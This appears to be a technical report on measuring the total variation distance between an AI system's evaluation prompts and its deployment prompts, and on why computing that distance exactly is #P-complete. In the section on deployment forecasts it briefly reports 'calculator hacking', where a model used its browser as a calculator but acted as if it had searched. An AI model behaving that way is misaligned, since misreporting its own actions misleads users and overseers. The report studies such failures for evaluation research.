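# Computing distances between evaluation and deployment input distributions: hardness and approximation

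## Two collections of inputs and the distance between them

Developers test an AI system on one collection of inputs, but after release it receives another. Before releasing a chatbot, for example, its developer runs it on an evaluation suite, a fixed set of perhaps 4,000 prompts, and counts how often it answers wrongly or dangerously. After release, people send it millions of prompts, and hardly any of them match a prompt in the suite word for word. The suite is probably weighted towards exam questions, because their answers are easy to grade. Users ask for help with a cover letter, paste in half a contract, or want relationship advice. If the chatbot fails more often on cover letters than on exam questions, its test score is a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

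Probability theory gives a way to measure the gap. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. The evaluation distribution, P, is the one that the suite's prompts are drawn from, or that the evaluator treats them as drawn from. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs that the system receives in real use. Any difference between P and Q counts as distribution shift. The same kinds of prompt may appear in both but in different proportions, or real use may include prompts that the suite lacks. Q also changes over time as users find new uses for the product, so strictly speaking there is a different Q every week.

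### Total variation distance

The standard measure for this gap is the total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and under Q. An event here is any set of inputs one cares to name: prompts about medicines, prompts longer than a page, prompts with a typing error in the first word. TV runs from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when no input can come from both. The same quantity has two other forms:

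TV(P, Q) = the maximum over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all inputs x

TV(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings of P and Q, of the probability that X ≠ Y

A small table with invented frequencies is enough to compute all three. Suppose every prompt belongs to one of four types.

| Prompt type | Share of tests (P) | Share of real use (Q) | P − Q | Smaller of the two |
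|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.35 | 0.10 |
| Coding request | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| Writing and editing | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Personal advice | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Four types make 16 possible events, counting the empty one. The event with the largest gap contains exactly the types that are more common in the tests than in real use, which are exam questions and coding requests. Its probability is 0.75 under P and 0.35 under Q, so TV is 0.40. Adding writing requests to the event would shrink the gap to 0.20, and dropping coding requests would shrink it to 0.35.

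The second form adds the absolute differences, 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.80, and halves the sum, which again gives 0.40. The halving is needed because both columns sum to 1, so P's total excess on some rows equals its total shortfall on the others, and the sum counts both. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024), in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, also write TV as the sum of the positive differences alone, which here is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40.

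The third form uses a coupling, which is a procedure that produces pairs of inputs, X for the test side and Y for the deployment side, such that the X's taken alone follow P and the Y's taken alone follow Q. Within a pair, the procedure may link X and Y in any way. If it draws them independently, they agree in type only about 21 per cent of the time. A better procedure matches as many as the proportions allow. Out of 100 pairs, it makes 10 with two exam questions, 25 with two coding requests, 20 with two writing requests and 5 with two requests for advice, which are the figures in the last column. The test side then has 35 exam questions and 5 coding requests left, and the deployment side has 20 writing requests and 20 requests for advice, so none of the remaining 40 pairs can match. X and Y therefore disagree in type with probability 0.40.

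No coupling does better, since matched pairs of exam questions cannot be more frequent than exam questions are in real use, and a similar limit holds on every other row. Dereziński, Epperly and Meyer (2026) call the general fact the coupling lemma in *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax = b*, a linear algebra paper whose appendix reviews TV. This may be the most concrete of the three forms for an evaluator. At a distance of 0.40, even the best possible matching leaves 40 of every 100 real prompts without a matching test prompt.

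All this depends on what counts as an input and on what the evaluator takes P to be. It is more useful to treat the suite's 4,000 prompts as a sample from a wider distribution, covering all the prompts that the same authors or procedure might have produced, than as the whole of P. Suppose they were the whole of P, each with probability 1/4,000, and one real prompt in a thousand matched one of them word for word. The event "this prompt is on the list" would then have probability 1 under P and 0.001 under Q, so TV would be at least 0.999. Nearly any fixed list of prompts would do about as badly, so the distance would be useless for choosing between suites. Treating the prompts as a sample makes P partly a modelling decision, and two careful people can disagree about it.

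### Guessing where an input came from

TV also measures how well one can tell P from Q given a single input. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, draws one input from P on heads or from Q on tails, and shows it to a discriminator, which is any procedure, human or machine, that guesses whether the input came from P or Q. The best possible discriminator is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

Any fixed guessing rule picks an event S and guesses "test" if the input lies in S and "deployment" otherwise. Its chance of being right is ½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S)), which equals ½ + ½(P(S) − Q(S)). The best rule maximises P(S) − Q(S), and that maximum is TV. In the example, the best rule guesses "test" for exam questions and coding requests. It is right on 75 per cent of test prompts and 65 per cent of real ones, or 70 per cent overall, which matches the formula. No rule does better than chance when TV = 0, and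 a perfect discriminator exists when TV = 1, although it may be hard to find or run.

The formula applies to a single input. A discriminator can do better when given several inputs from the same source. With three prompts and a majority vote, the same rule is right about 78 per cent of the time. So even if the distance for single prompts is modest, a discriminator may identify the source of a long batch with near certainty.

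### Processing can only shrink the distance

The table compared types of prompt, and an evaluation suite consists of prompts. The data processing inequality connects the two. For any function f of the input,

TV(f(X), f(Y)) ≤ TV(X, Y)

where X follows P and Y follows Q. No way of summarising, labelling, translating or otherwise transforming the inputs can push the two distributions further apart. The reason is simple for an ordinary function. Any event about f(x) is also an event about x, namely the set of inputs that f sends there, so the maximum on the left runs over fewer events than the maximum on the right. The inequality also holds if f involves some randomness, provided it treats inputs from both sources by the same rule.

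So the 0.40 in the example is a lower bound. The function that sorts prompts into four types ignores everything else about them, and the distance between the full prompts could be 0.40 or 0.95. A cruder function can miss even more. Suppose an analyst records only whether a prompt is long or short, and that exam questions and writing requests are long while the other two types are short. Long prompts then make up 65 per cent of the tests and 50 per cent of real use, so the distance falls to 0.15, even though the prompts are the same. Comparing only the first message of each conversation, or only the numerical vectors that some model computes from the text, also gives a lower bound. A large distance after processing therefore proves that the original distance is large, but a small one doesn't show that the original distance is small.

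The inequality applies to the tested system too. A chatbot's reply is a function of the user's input, usually with some randomness. So as long as the chatbot stays the same, the distance between its replies in testing and its replies in use cannot exceed the distance between the inputs.

TV is more useful here than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence because evaluation suites routinely leave out some kinds of real prompt, which makes KL infinite. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compare the text that different servers produce from the same language model, and they note that earlier work of this kind often used KL. KL is the average, over inputs from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is infinite if anything that occurs under the first distribution has probability zero under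 the second. If the suite in the example replaced its personal-advice prompts with more exam questions, TV would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, but the KL divergence of Q from P would become infinite, because a quarter of real prompts would belong to a type that never occurs in the tests. KL is more convenient for a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), because it splits into a sum of per-token terms. TV does not, which causes much of the difficulty of computing it.

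### What an evaluator has to work with

The calculation took a minute with four types and all eight frequencies on paper. In general, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, if the probability of every possible input is listed under both distributions, computing the half-sum takes time proportional to the length of the list. For prompts, the list has N entries, one for each possible prompt, and N grows exponentially with n, the number of tokens in a prompt. Qwen, one of the model families that Price and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, so there are roughly 10^518 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Even if an evaluator reduces each prompt to 100 yes-or-no features, N is 2^100, and a computer that handled a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

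Such a list is too long to write out, so an algorithm has to work from something shorter, called its access model. Four access models matter.

The strongest form of access is to the parameters, a short description that determines every probability. If the 100 features are independent, 100 numbers, one per feature, determine all 2^100 probabilities. Theorists call this a product distribution. Next, the algorithm may have a program that generates inputs, whose code it can read and which it can run as often as it likes. Or it may be able to submit a prompt x and receive its probability P(x). Language models come close to this when their operators expose the probability of each next token, because multiplying those probabilities along the prompt gives the probability of the whole prompt. Finally, the algorithm may have only samples, m inputs drawn from the distribution. *A Survey on Distribution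 Testing* (Canonne, 2020) calls this the traditional model of that field.

For test prompts, which of these an evaluator has depends on how the suite was made. If a script filled in templates, the evaluator has the program and very likely its parameters. If a language model wrote the prompts, the evaluator can run it again for more, and can look up probabilities if the model exposes them. But people usually remove duplicates and bad items afterwards, so the model's probabilities no longer match the suite exactly. If human experts wrote the prompts, or someone collected them from old exams, the evaluator has only samples, and getting more costs money.

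The distribution of deployment prompts, Q, is almost always known only through samples, because there is no explicit model of what users will write. A developer has logs, subject to privacy rules and retention periods. An outside evaluator may have a public collection of conversations from another product, or nothing. Before release, there are no samples from Q, only guesses based on earlier products and trial users.

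One could try to work around this by training a language model on the logs and using its probabilities, but these may differ from Q's. TV obeys the triangle inequality (the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances to a third), so if the model is within 0.1 of Q, the distance from P to the model is within 0.1 of the distance from P to Q. But showing that the model is within 0.1 of Q requires estimating a TV distance to Q, which is the original problem.

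### Two kinds of error

Most algorithms for TV return an estimate, and it matters whether the error is additive or relative. An estimate has additive error ε if it lies within ε of the true distance. It has relative error ε if it lies within a factor 1 ± ε of the true distance, however small that distance is.

If ε is 0.05 and the true distance is 0.40, additive error allows estimates from 0.35 to 0.45 and relative error allows estimates from 0.38 to 0.42, so the two guarantees are similar. If the true distance is 0.001, relative error allows 0.00095 to 0.00105, but additive error allows 0 to 0.051, so the estimate could be zero or about fifty times too large. Since TV never exceeds 1, an estimate with relative error ε also has additive error ε, but an estimate with additive error ε can have a much larger relative error when the distance is small. In the extreme case, which Bhattacharyya,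 Cormode and colleagues (2026) give in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, a generic additive estimator cannot distinguish a distance that shrinks exponentially with n from zero.

Additive error is acceptable to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a suite roughly resembles real use. Relative error becomes important when even a tiny distance matters, for instance because the failures of concern have an even smaller probability.

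### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of that size, such as n². For n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2^n has 31 digits. The class of yes-or-no problems with polynomial-time algorithms is called P. This report also uses P for the evaluation distribution, and the letter always means the distribution except here and in the next paragraph.

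NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups. Whether P equals NP is still open, though Fortnow firmly believes that it does not.

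The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, so the corresponding task is to count every such group of 300. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any problem in #P. Computing TV somewhat resembles counting, since its half-sum has one term for each of N inputs.

#P-complete problems are believed, but not proved, to lack polynomial-time algorithms. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula made of three-variable clauses. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm also counts the solutions, in time that grows more slowly than any such exponential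 but faster than any polynomial. So "hard" should mean that no polynomial-time algorithm is known, not that the time must grow exponentially. Nothing has become easier in practice, however. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

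In November Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size formula-like circuit made only of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a #P-complete function of a matrix. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and whether they can compute #P functions in polynomial time remains open, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

An FPRAS, or fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, is an algorithm that uses random choices and, with high probability, returns an estimate between (1 − ε)TV and (1 + ε)TV, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. An FPTAS gives the same accuracy without randomness, so its answer is always within these bounds. Making ε ten times smaller may multiply the running time of either by a hundred or a thousand, but the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.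 A #P-complete problem can still have an FPRAS, because counting to within one per cent sometimes takes far less time than counting exactly.

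## What a small distance would tell an evaluator

If TV is small, an evaluator can use the failure rate in testing to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Suppose the chatbot fails on every input in some set S and on no others. Its failure rate is then P(S) in testing and Q(S) in deployment. TV is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set, so the two failure rates differ by at most TV, even if the evaluator doesn't know what is in S. With a test failure rate of 5 per cent and a TV of 0.02, the deployment rate must lie between 3 and 7 per cent. Cryptographers, who call TV the statistical distance, routinely use the same inequality, and *Lower Bounds on Signatures from Symmetric Primitives* (2008) lists it among its well-known facts.

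A real chatbot can answer the same prompt well nine times and badly the tenth. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore treats failure as a probability that varies from prompt to prompt. It computes each model's average failure rate from 9,000 replies to the same 90 prompts, and multiplying that rate by the expected traffic gives a forecast number of incidents.

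Randomness of this kind doesn't weaken the guarantee. Let r(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. Then

deployment failure rate − test failure rate = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) r(x), summed over all inputs x

Inputs that are rarer in deployment than in testing can only lower this sum. For all other inputs, r(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most Q's total excess over P, which is TV. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction. The reason is easier to see with a coupling (X, Y) of P and Q. When X and Y are the same input, the probability of failure is the same, so any difference in the failure rates must come from pairs where X and Y differ. Under the best coupling, such pairs occur with probability TV.

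The argument works for any score between 0 and 1 and any definition of failure, so a single bound on TV covers them all. This is useful because the comparison between two models can depend on what counts as a failure. In the stress tests just described, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10 per cent of replies and Gemma produced almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14 per cent.

### What has to stay the same

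The calculation used the same function r for both settings, which assumes that the system fails on a given input with the same probability in testing and in deployment. Even an exact comparison of the inputs cannot establish this.

The premise can fail when a system uses tools. A chatbot with web search gets different results for the same question in March and in June. The premise can also fail when a product stores earlier chats, because two users may then get different replies to the same words. Users also adapt to the system. Someone who gets a refusal rephrases the request, so later prompts depend on the system's earlier replies, and a Q measured with last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

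Even the software that runs the model can matter. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, calculated how far one Llama model's rate of compliance with harmful requests could move when the serving software changed. On one benchmark, switching to a different engine at ordinary precision could move the rate by at most five percentage points. The possible ranges were wide when they also compressed the model's weights, and on another benchmark one compressed version's actual rate fell almost to the bottom of its range.

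OpenAI has measured how much such changes matter compared with changes in the prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models would misbehave by having them answer prompts from real conversations with earlier models. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release. When they removed the difference in prompts by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment, the largest errors mostly remained. They calculate that with a perfectly matched environment the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the production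 version and which they have since fixed. Even an exact TV between the two sets of prompts would not have reflected most of this error. Adaptation by users seems to have mattered less, since simulating several turns of conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

Adding a term for the change in behaviour repairs the guarantee. The deployment failure rate is then at most the test rate, plus TV, plus the average change in r(x) between the two settings. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this form for classifiers such as spam filters. Its middle term is twice TV, and its last term measures how much two groups of users disagree about what is spam. They expected the last term to be small in practice, but *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025)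 points out that it can be meaningless, because when only one group receives an input, the other group's rule for it could be anything.

The other fix is to count the system prompt, stored memories and search results as part of the input. This makes the premise much more plausible, but TV cannot decrease and may increase, because the prompt alone is a function of this longer input.

### Rare failures

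Suppose a system fails on 1 test prompt in 10,000 and TV is 0.01. This distance is so small that the best discriminator guesses the source of a prompt correctly only 50.5 per cent of the time. The deployment failure rate could still be as high as 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. Over a million deployment prompts, the evaluator would expect 100 failures and might get 10,100.

A system can fail on one per cent of deployment prompts even when the deployment distribution Q is within total variation (TV) distance 0.01 of the evaluation distribution P. If the system never fails under P, moving one per cent of the probability from harmless prompts to prompts that make it fail produces a Q at distance 0.01 with exactly that failure rate.

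So TV has to be small compared with the failure rate of interest. To guarantee that failures at most double, TV must be no larger than the test failure rate. Failure rates in real products are often tiny. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 cases of disallowed self-harm content per 100,000 replies. To rule out a doubling from that level, an evaluator would have to show that TV is at most 0.000037, and an estimate with an additive error of 0.01 is far too imprecise for that. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but its absolute error was only 33.5 cases per 100,000, which a TV of 0.0004 would allow. Williams and colleagues say that they care less about absolute errors than about large multiplicative ones, so they would want a different kind of bound.

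### Bounding the ratio instead

Suppose no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ c·P(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by r(x) and summing over all inputs gives

deployment failure rate ≤ c × test failure rate

With c = 2, a test rate of 1 in 10,000 guarantees a deployment rate of at most 1 in 5,000, even though the two distributions may be far apart. For example, if real users send only half of the tested inputs, each twice as often as in testing, then c is 2 and TV is 0.5.

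A similar bound can help when the system itself changes. Suppose the testers drew one reply per prompt, but the product draws ten and shows the one that a scoring model rates highest. Kulynych and Asoodeh proved that a failure rate of p then becomes at most 1 − (1 − p)^10, whatever scoring model is used. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is just under 1 in 1,000. The TV between single and selected replies can be about 0.70, so a bound based on TV alone would allow the system to fail on about 70 per cent of prompts.

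In the four-type example, personal advice makes up 5 per cent of the tests and 25 per cent of real use, so c is 5. The table compares the bounds at several test failure rates, assuming the mix of prompts within each type doesn't change. The last column gives the true worst case. Kulynych and Asoodeh find it by placing failures first in the type with the highest ratio of Q to P, then in the next, until the failures add up to the test failure rate.

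| Test failure rate | Limit from TV = 0.40 | Limit from c = 5 | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40.01% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 41% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 25% | 65% | no limit | 65% |

The ratio gives the exact answer for rare failures, where total variation distance is close to useless, but the reverse is true when the failure rate is 25 per cent.

Like the KL divergence, c is infinite if the tests miss any region of real use, because no multiple of P(x) = 0 is large enough. An infinite value can reflect a real risk, since a system tested without personal-advice prompts could fail on every request for advice and still have a perfect test score. But c is also infinite if the missing region is one prompt in a billion, and real use nearly always contains something the tests lack, such as a new file type or a rare language.

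A mixed bound copes better. Choose any multiplier c, and call the largest value of Q(S) − c·P(S), over all events S, the excess. Then

deployment failure rate ≤ c × test failure rate + excess

Both earlier bounds are special cases, because the excess equals TV when c = 1 and zero when c is the maximum ratio. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that the best choice of c always gives the true worst case. Suppose again that the suite has exam questions in place of personal advice, which makes TV 0.45. With c = 2 the excess is 0.25, so a test failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows a deployment failure rate of up to 25.02 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the quarter of real prompts that the suite leaves out.

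Ratios matter for the severity of the worst failure as well as for the failure rate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give each input a risk score, which measures how close the system comes to failing on it. They prove that the highest scores in a large enough deployment can exceed those in an equally large test by any margin, even if the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. Their construction mixes in a riskier kind of input that is so rare that only about two are likely to appear in the whole deployment, so TV is also close to zero. A bound on ratios helps because, if high scores are at most c times as frequent in deployment as in testing, the worst of a million deployment inputs should be no worse than one would expect from c million test inputs.

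### A date stamp, and the opposite case

Suppose the product adds the current date to each prompt, and every date in real use is later than any date in the tests. The event "this prompt carries a new date" has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so TV is 1, the largest possible distance. But if the system ignores the date and the prompts are otherwise alike, its failure rate doesn't change. The ratio c is also infinite, so the other bound doesn't help either.

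An evaluator can fix this by stripping the stamps before comparing the prompts, provided the system's failures don't depend on the stamp. The guarantee then requires only the distance between the stripped prompts. But the evaluator has to know that the failures don't depend on the stamp. A chatbot's answer to a question about tax deadlines may well depend on the date, so stripping the stamp could easily remove the feature that causes the failures.

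In the opposite case, real use matches the tests except that one prompt in a thousand belongs to a new kind, on which the system always fails. The total variation (TV) distance is then 0.001. If the system never failed in testing, its failure rate rises from 0 to 0.001 in deployment, which is the full TV distance. At ten million prompts a day, that is 10,000 failures a day.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a simple model that covers both cases. Some inputs trigger different behaviour from the rest. Let them make up a share a of the tests and a larger share b of real use, and let L be the difference in failure rate between the two groups. If nothing else changes, TV is b − a, and the overall failure rate changes by (b − a) × L. The date stamp has b − a = 1 and L = 0, whereas the new kind of prompt has b − a = 0.001 and L = 1. TV measures only b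 − a, so using it to bound the change in failure rate means assuming the worst case, L = 1. Srivastava's own example is a self-driving car that is tested with very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Here b − a is close to 1, and L depends on how the car handles snow, which the tests barely measured.

### Whether such caution is worth having

The best argument for TV is that it covers every feature of the prompts, so an evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which failures will appear. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an evaluator who had compared test and real prompts only on features related to known failures might have left out whatever triggers it. TV also stays useful after release. If a new kind of failure is discovered six months later, the evaluator can regrade the saved test replies for it and add TV to the resulting failure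 rate to get an upper bound on the rate in deployment, as long as the premise still holds and the two distributions haven't changed.

However, the actual deployment failure rate may be far below the worst case. If the four types of prompt had failure rates of 1 per cent for exam questions, 2 for coding, 6 for writing and 10 for advice, the overall rate would be 2.75 per cent in the test and 5.5 per cent in deployment. The rate doubles, but the upper limit implied by TV is 42.75 per cent. To reach that limit, the system would have to fail on nearly every input that is more common in deployment than in the test. Ben-David and colleagues call the measure "overly strict" because it takes the maximum over all events, when only some of them could be the set of a classifier's mistakes.

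How strict a TV bound is in practice depends on how a system came to fail on some inputs and not others. Developers fix the failures that their tests reveal, so the remaining failures are likely to be on inputs that the tests rarely cover. A TV bound has to hold even in this case, so its pessimism is probably less absurd than it looks with the invented numbers. Still, TV seems most useful for common failures, where an extra percentage point or two is tolerable. For failures at a few per 100,000, almost no real pair of distributions will be close enough, and the evaluator will have to limit the distance to a chosen class of tests or estimate the failure rate directly from traffic.

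Another, more practical objection is that distances between distributions seem difficult to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe bounding a classifier's loss by such a distance as the standard approach, but they abandon it for this reason.

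## Why exact total variation is hard to compute even for independent coordinates

TV is hard to compute exactly even for product distributions, the simplest distributions over long inputs. Suppose an evaluator reduces every prompt to n independent yes-or-no features, such as "mentions a medicine" or "contains code". Feature i appears in a fraction p_i of test prompts and q_i of real ones. Under either distribution, the probability of a full list of answers x is the product of the probabilities of its n individual answers.

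Several other distances have formulas that compute them from these 2n shares. Comparing those distances with TV shows why the same approach fails for TV.

### Three distances that split up by coordinate

The KL divergence has already appeared as an average log-ratio. The chi-square divergence adds up squared differences, each divided by Q's probability. The Hellinger distance, H, compares square roots of probabilities. In symbols, with every sum running over all inputs x:

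KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

Some authors leave out the ½ in H². *Testing Product Distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the version here, which keeps H between 0 and 1.

All three sums have 2^n terms, but for product distributions we can compute them without adding up every term. With KL, the logarithm turns a product of ratios into a sum of logarithms, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So the KL divergence between the full distributions is the sum of the KL divergences for the separate features.

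The other two rely on expanding a product of sums. Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 under P and 0.5 under Q. For one coin, the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) is √0.30 + √0.20, or about 0.9949. For two independent coins of this kind, the sum is (√0.30 + √0.20)², which expands into four terms, one for each of the outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT. For 500 coins the expansion has 2^500 terms, but we can compute its value directly as (√0.30 + √0.20)^500. This sum equals 1 − H², so 1 − H² for the whole distribution is the product of its values for the individual coordinates. The same reasoning shows that 1 + χ² multiplies across coordinates.

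| Distance | One coin | How coins combine | 500 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0201 | add | 10.07 |
| Chi-square | 0.04 | multiply 1 + χ² | about 330 million |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0051 | multiply 1 − H² | 0.921 |

### What the absolute value does

TV for one coin is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10. For two coins the calculation needs all four outcomes.

| Outcome | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
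| HT | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| TH | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| TT | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |

The only positive difference is 0.11, so TV is 0.11. The second coin is as biased as the first but adds only 0.01. With a third coin, the best event is "at least two heads", which has probability 0.648 under P and 0.5 under Q, so TV rises by 0.038 to 0.148.

The mixed outcomes explain this unevenness. In HT, the first coin is evidence for P and the second is evidence for Q, and they nearly cancel. Whether P(x) or Q(x) is larger depends on all the coordinates at once. Without the absolute value, Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) would be easy to compute but always zero, because P and Q each sum to 1. With the absolute value, we have to find the sign of each term before adding it, and the absolute difference of two products isn't a product, so we can't get the sum by multiplying brackets.

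The TVs of the separate coordinates don't determine the overall TV either. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) shows this with a pair of examples. Suppose there are 500 independent features, each with a TV of 0.002 between test prompts and real ones. If each feature occurs in one test prompt in 500 and never in real use, the overall TV is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 0.63. If each occurs in 50.1 per cent of test prompts and 49.9 per cent of real ones, the overall TV is at most 0.045. The first TV is much larger because seeing any one of the rare features proves that the prompt came from the tests, while seeing a common feature is very weak evidence.

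Kontorovich showed that any upper and lower bounds on TV that use only the per-coordinate distances must, in the worst case, differ by a factor of order √n. Avital, Kontorovich and Salafatinos (2026) showed in *TV over Bernoulli Products* that when every probability is at most 1/n², TV lies between a quarter of the sum of the per-coordinate gaps and the sum itself. When the probabilities are near one half, TV behaves more like the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so many small gaps count for much less.

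### Five hundred coins

Now take 500 of the 0.6 coins. Nobody can list 2^500 outcomes, but Hellinger distance gives a lower bound on TV. As in the four-type example, 1 − TV is the sum of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all inputs. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so 1 − TV is at most Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which is 1 − H². Hence

TV ≥ H²

For 500 coins, 1 − H² is about 0.079, so TV exceeds 0.92.

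The true value, about 0.976, can be computed here because the coins are identical. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) points out that all strings with the same number of heads then have differences of the same sign, so merging them loses no distance. That leaves 501 possible counts to compare. The best discriminator guesses "test" when there are 276 or more heads, and is right about 98.8 per cent of the time.

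So a gap of ten percentage points in each feature, too small to notice in a handful of prompts, brings TV close to its maximum of 1. Even if the system never failed in testing, the TV guarantee would still allow it to fail on 97.6 per cent of real prompts. With smaller gaps, TV still approaches 1 but needs more features to get there. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues show that for n identical coins biased near one half, TV grows roughly as the gap times √n until it levels off near 1. If the heads probability were 0.51 instead of 0.6, TV would pass 0.9 at about 27,000 coins.

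If all 500 features always took the same value instead of being independent, TV would stay at 0.10, because the other 499 would add no evidence. Real prompts fall between these two cases, since a prompt that contains code is also more likely to contain brackets and less likely to ask about a divorce. But long prompts and conversations have so many partly separate features that it is reasonable to expect a TV close to 1 by default. As with the date stamp, a TV that high doesn't mean that the system fails more often in use.

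### The proof of #P-completeness

Identical coins were easy because only the number of heads mattered. If every coordinate has its own pair of probabilities, P(x) may take 2^n different values, so merging outcomes no longer helps. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that computing TV exactly between product distributions is #P-complete. A fast exact algorithm could be used to solve a counting problem already known to be #P-hard.

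That problem is counting subset products, which means finding how many subsets of given whole numbers a_1, …, a_n multiply to exactly a target T. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6, the answer is two, because {6} and {2, 3} each have product 6.

The proof starts by turning each number a_i into a coin that lands heads with probability a_i/(1 + a_i), so that heads is a_i times as likely as tails. The three coins have heads probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7, and all three land tails with probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/84. Changing a coin from tails to heads multiplies the string's probability by that coin's number, so a string's probability is 1/84 times the product of the numbers whose coins show heads. Subsets with product 6 therefore match strings with probability exactly v = 6/84. The task is now to count the strings x with P(x) = v.

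Next, the proof builds a pair of product distributions whose TV depends on how P(x) compares with v. To get P′, add to P one extra coin that always lands heads. To get Q′, take n fair coins and add an extra coin with heads probability v·2^n. A string that ends in heads has probability P(x) under P′, and 2^−n × v·2^n = v under Q′. A string that ends in tails has probability zero under P′, so it contributes nothing to the sum of positive differences. So

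TV(P′, Q′) = Σ (P(x) − v), summed over the strings with P(x) > v

In the example, the eight strings have probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 12, 18 and 36 eighty-fourths. Only the last three exceed v, by 6, 12 and 30 eighty-fourths, so TV(P′, Q′) is 48/84, or 4/7.

The two strings we want to count add nothing to this total, because their difference is zero. To make them contribute, the proof adds one more coin to each side, with a tiny bias β. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + β under P″ and ½ − β under Q″. Each earlier string now splits in two, and its contribution falls into one of three cases.

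If P(x) is above v, both halves still have positive differences. These add up to P(x) − v, as before, because the biases cancel. If P(x) is below v, both halves still have negative differences and contribute nothing. But if P(x) equals v, the half that ends in heads has a difference of v(½ + β) − v(½ − β) = 2βv, while the other half has a negative difference. So each tie adds exactly 2βv to TV, and nothing else changes. Rearranging gives the formula for the case v < 2^−n:

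number of strings with P(x) = v  =  (TV(P″, Q″) − TV(P′, Q′)) / (2βv)

With β = 0.1, TV(P″, Q″) in the example is 0.6. Subtracting 4/7 leaves 1/35, and 2βv is 1/70, so the count is 2.

The bias β has to be small enough to break ties without changing the order of any pair that was not tied. In the example, 0.1 is small enough because the nearest other values, 3/84 and 12/84, are far from 6/84. In general, some P(x) may be extremely close to v without equaling it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write each parameter with m binary digits, so P(x) and v have at most nm digits each. This guarantees a minimum gap between them whenever they differ, and β = 2^(−3nm) is always small enough. Writing down this β takes only about 3nm digits, so building the distributions remains quick.

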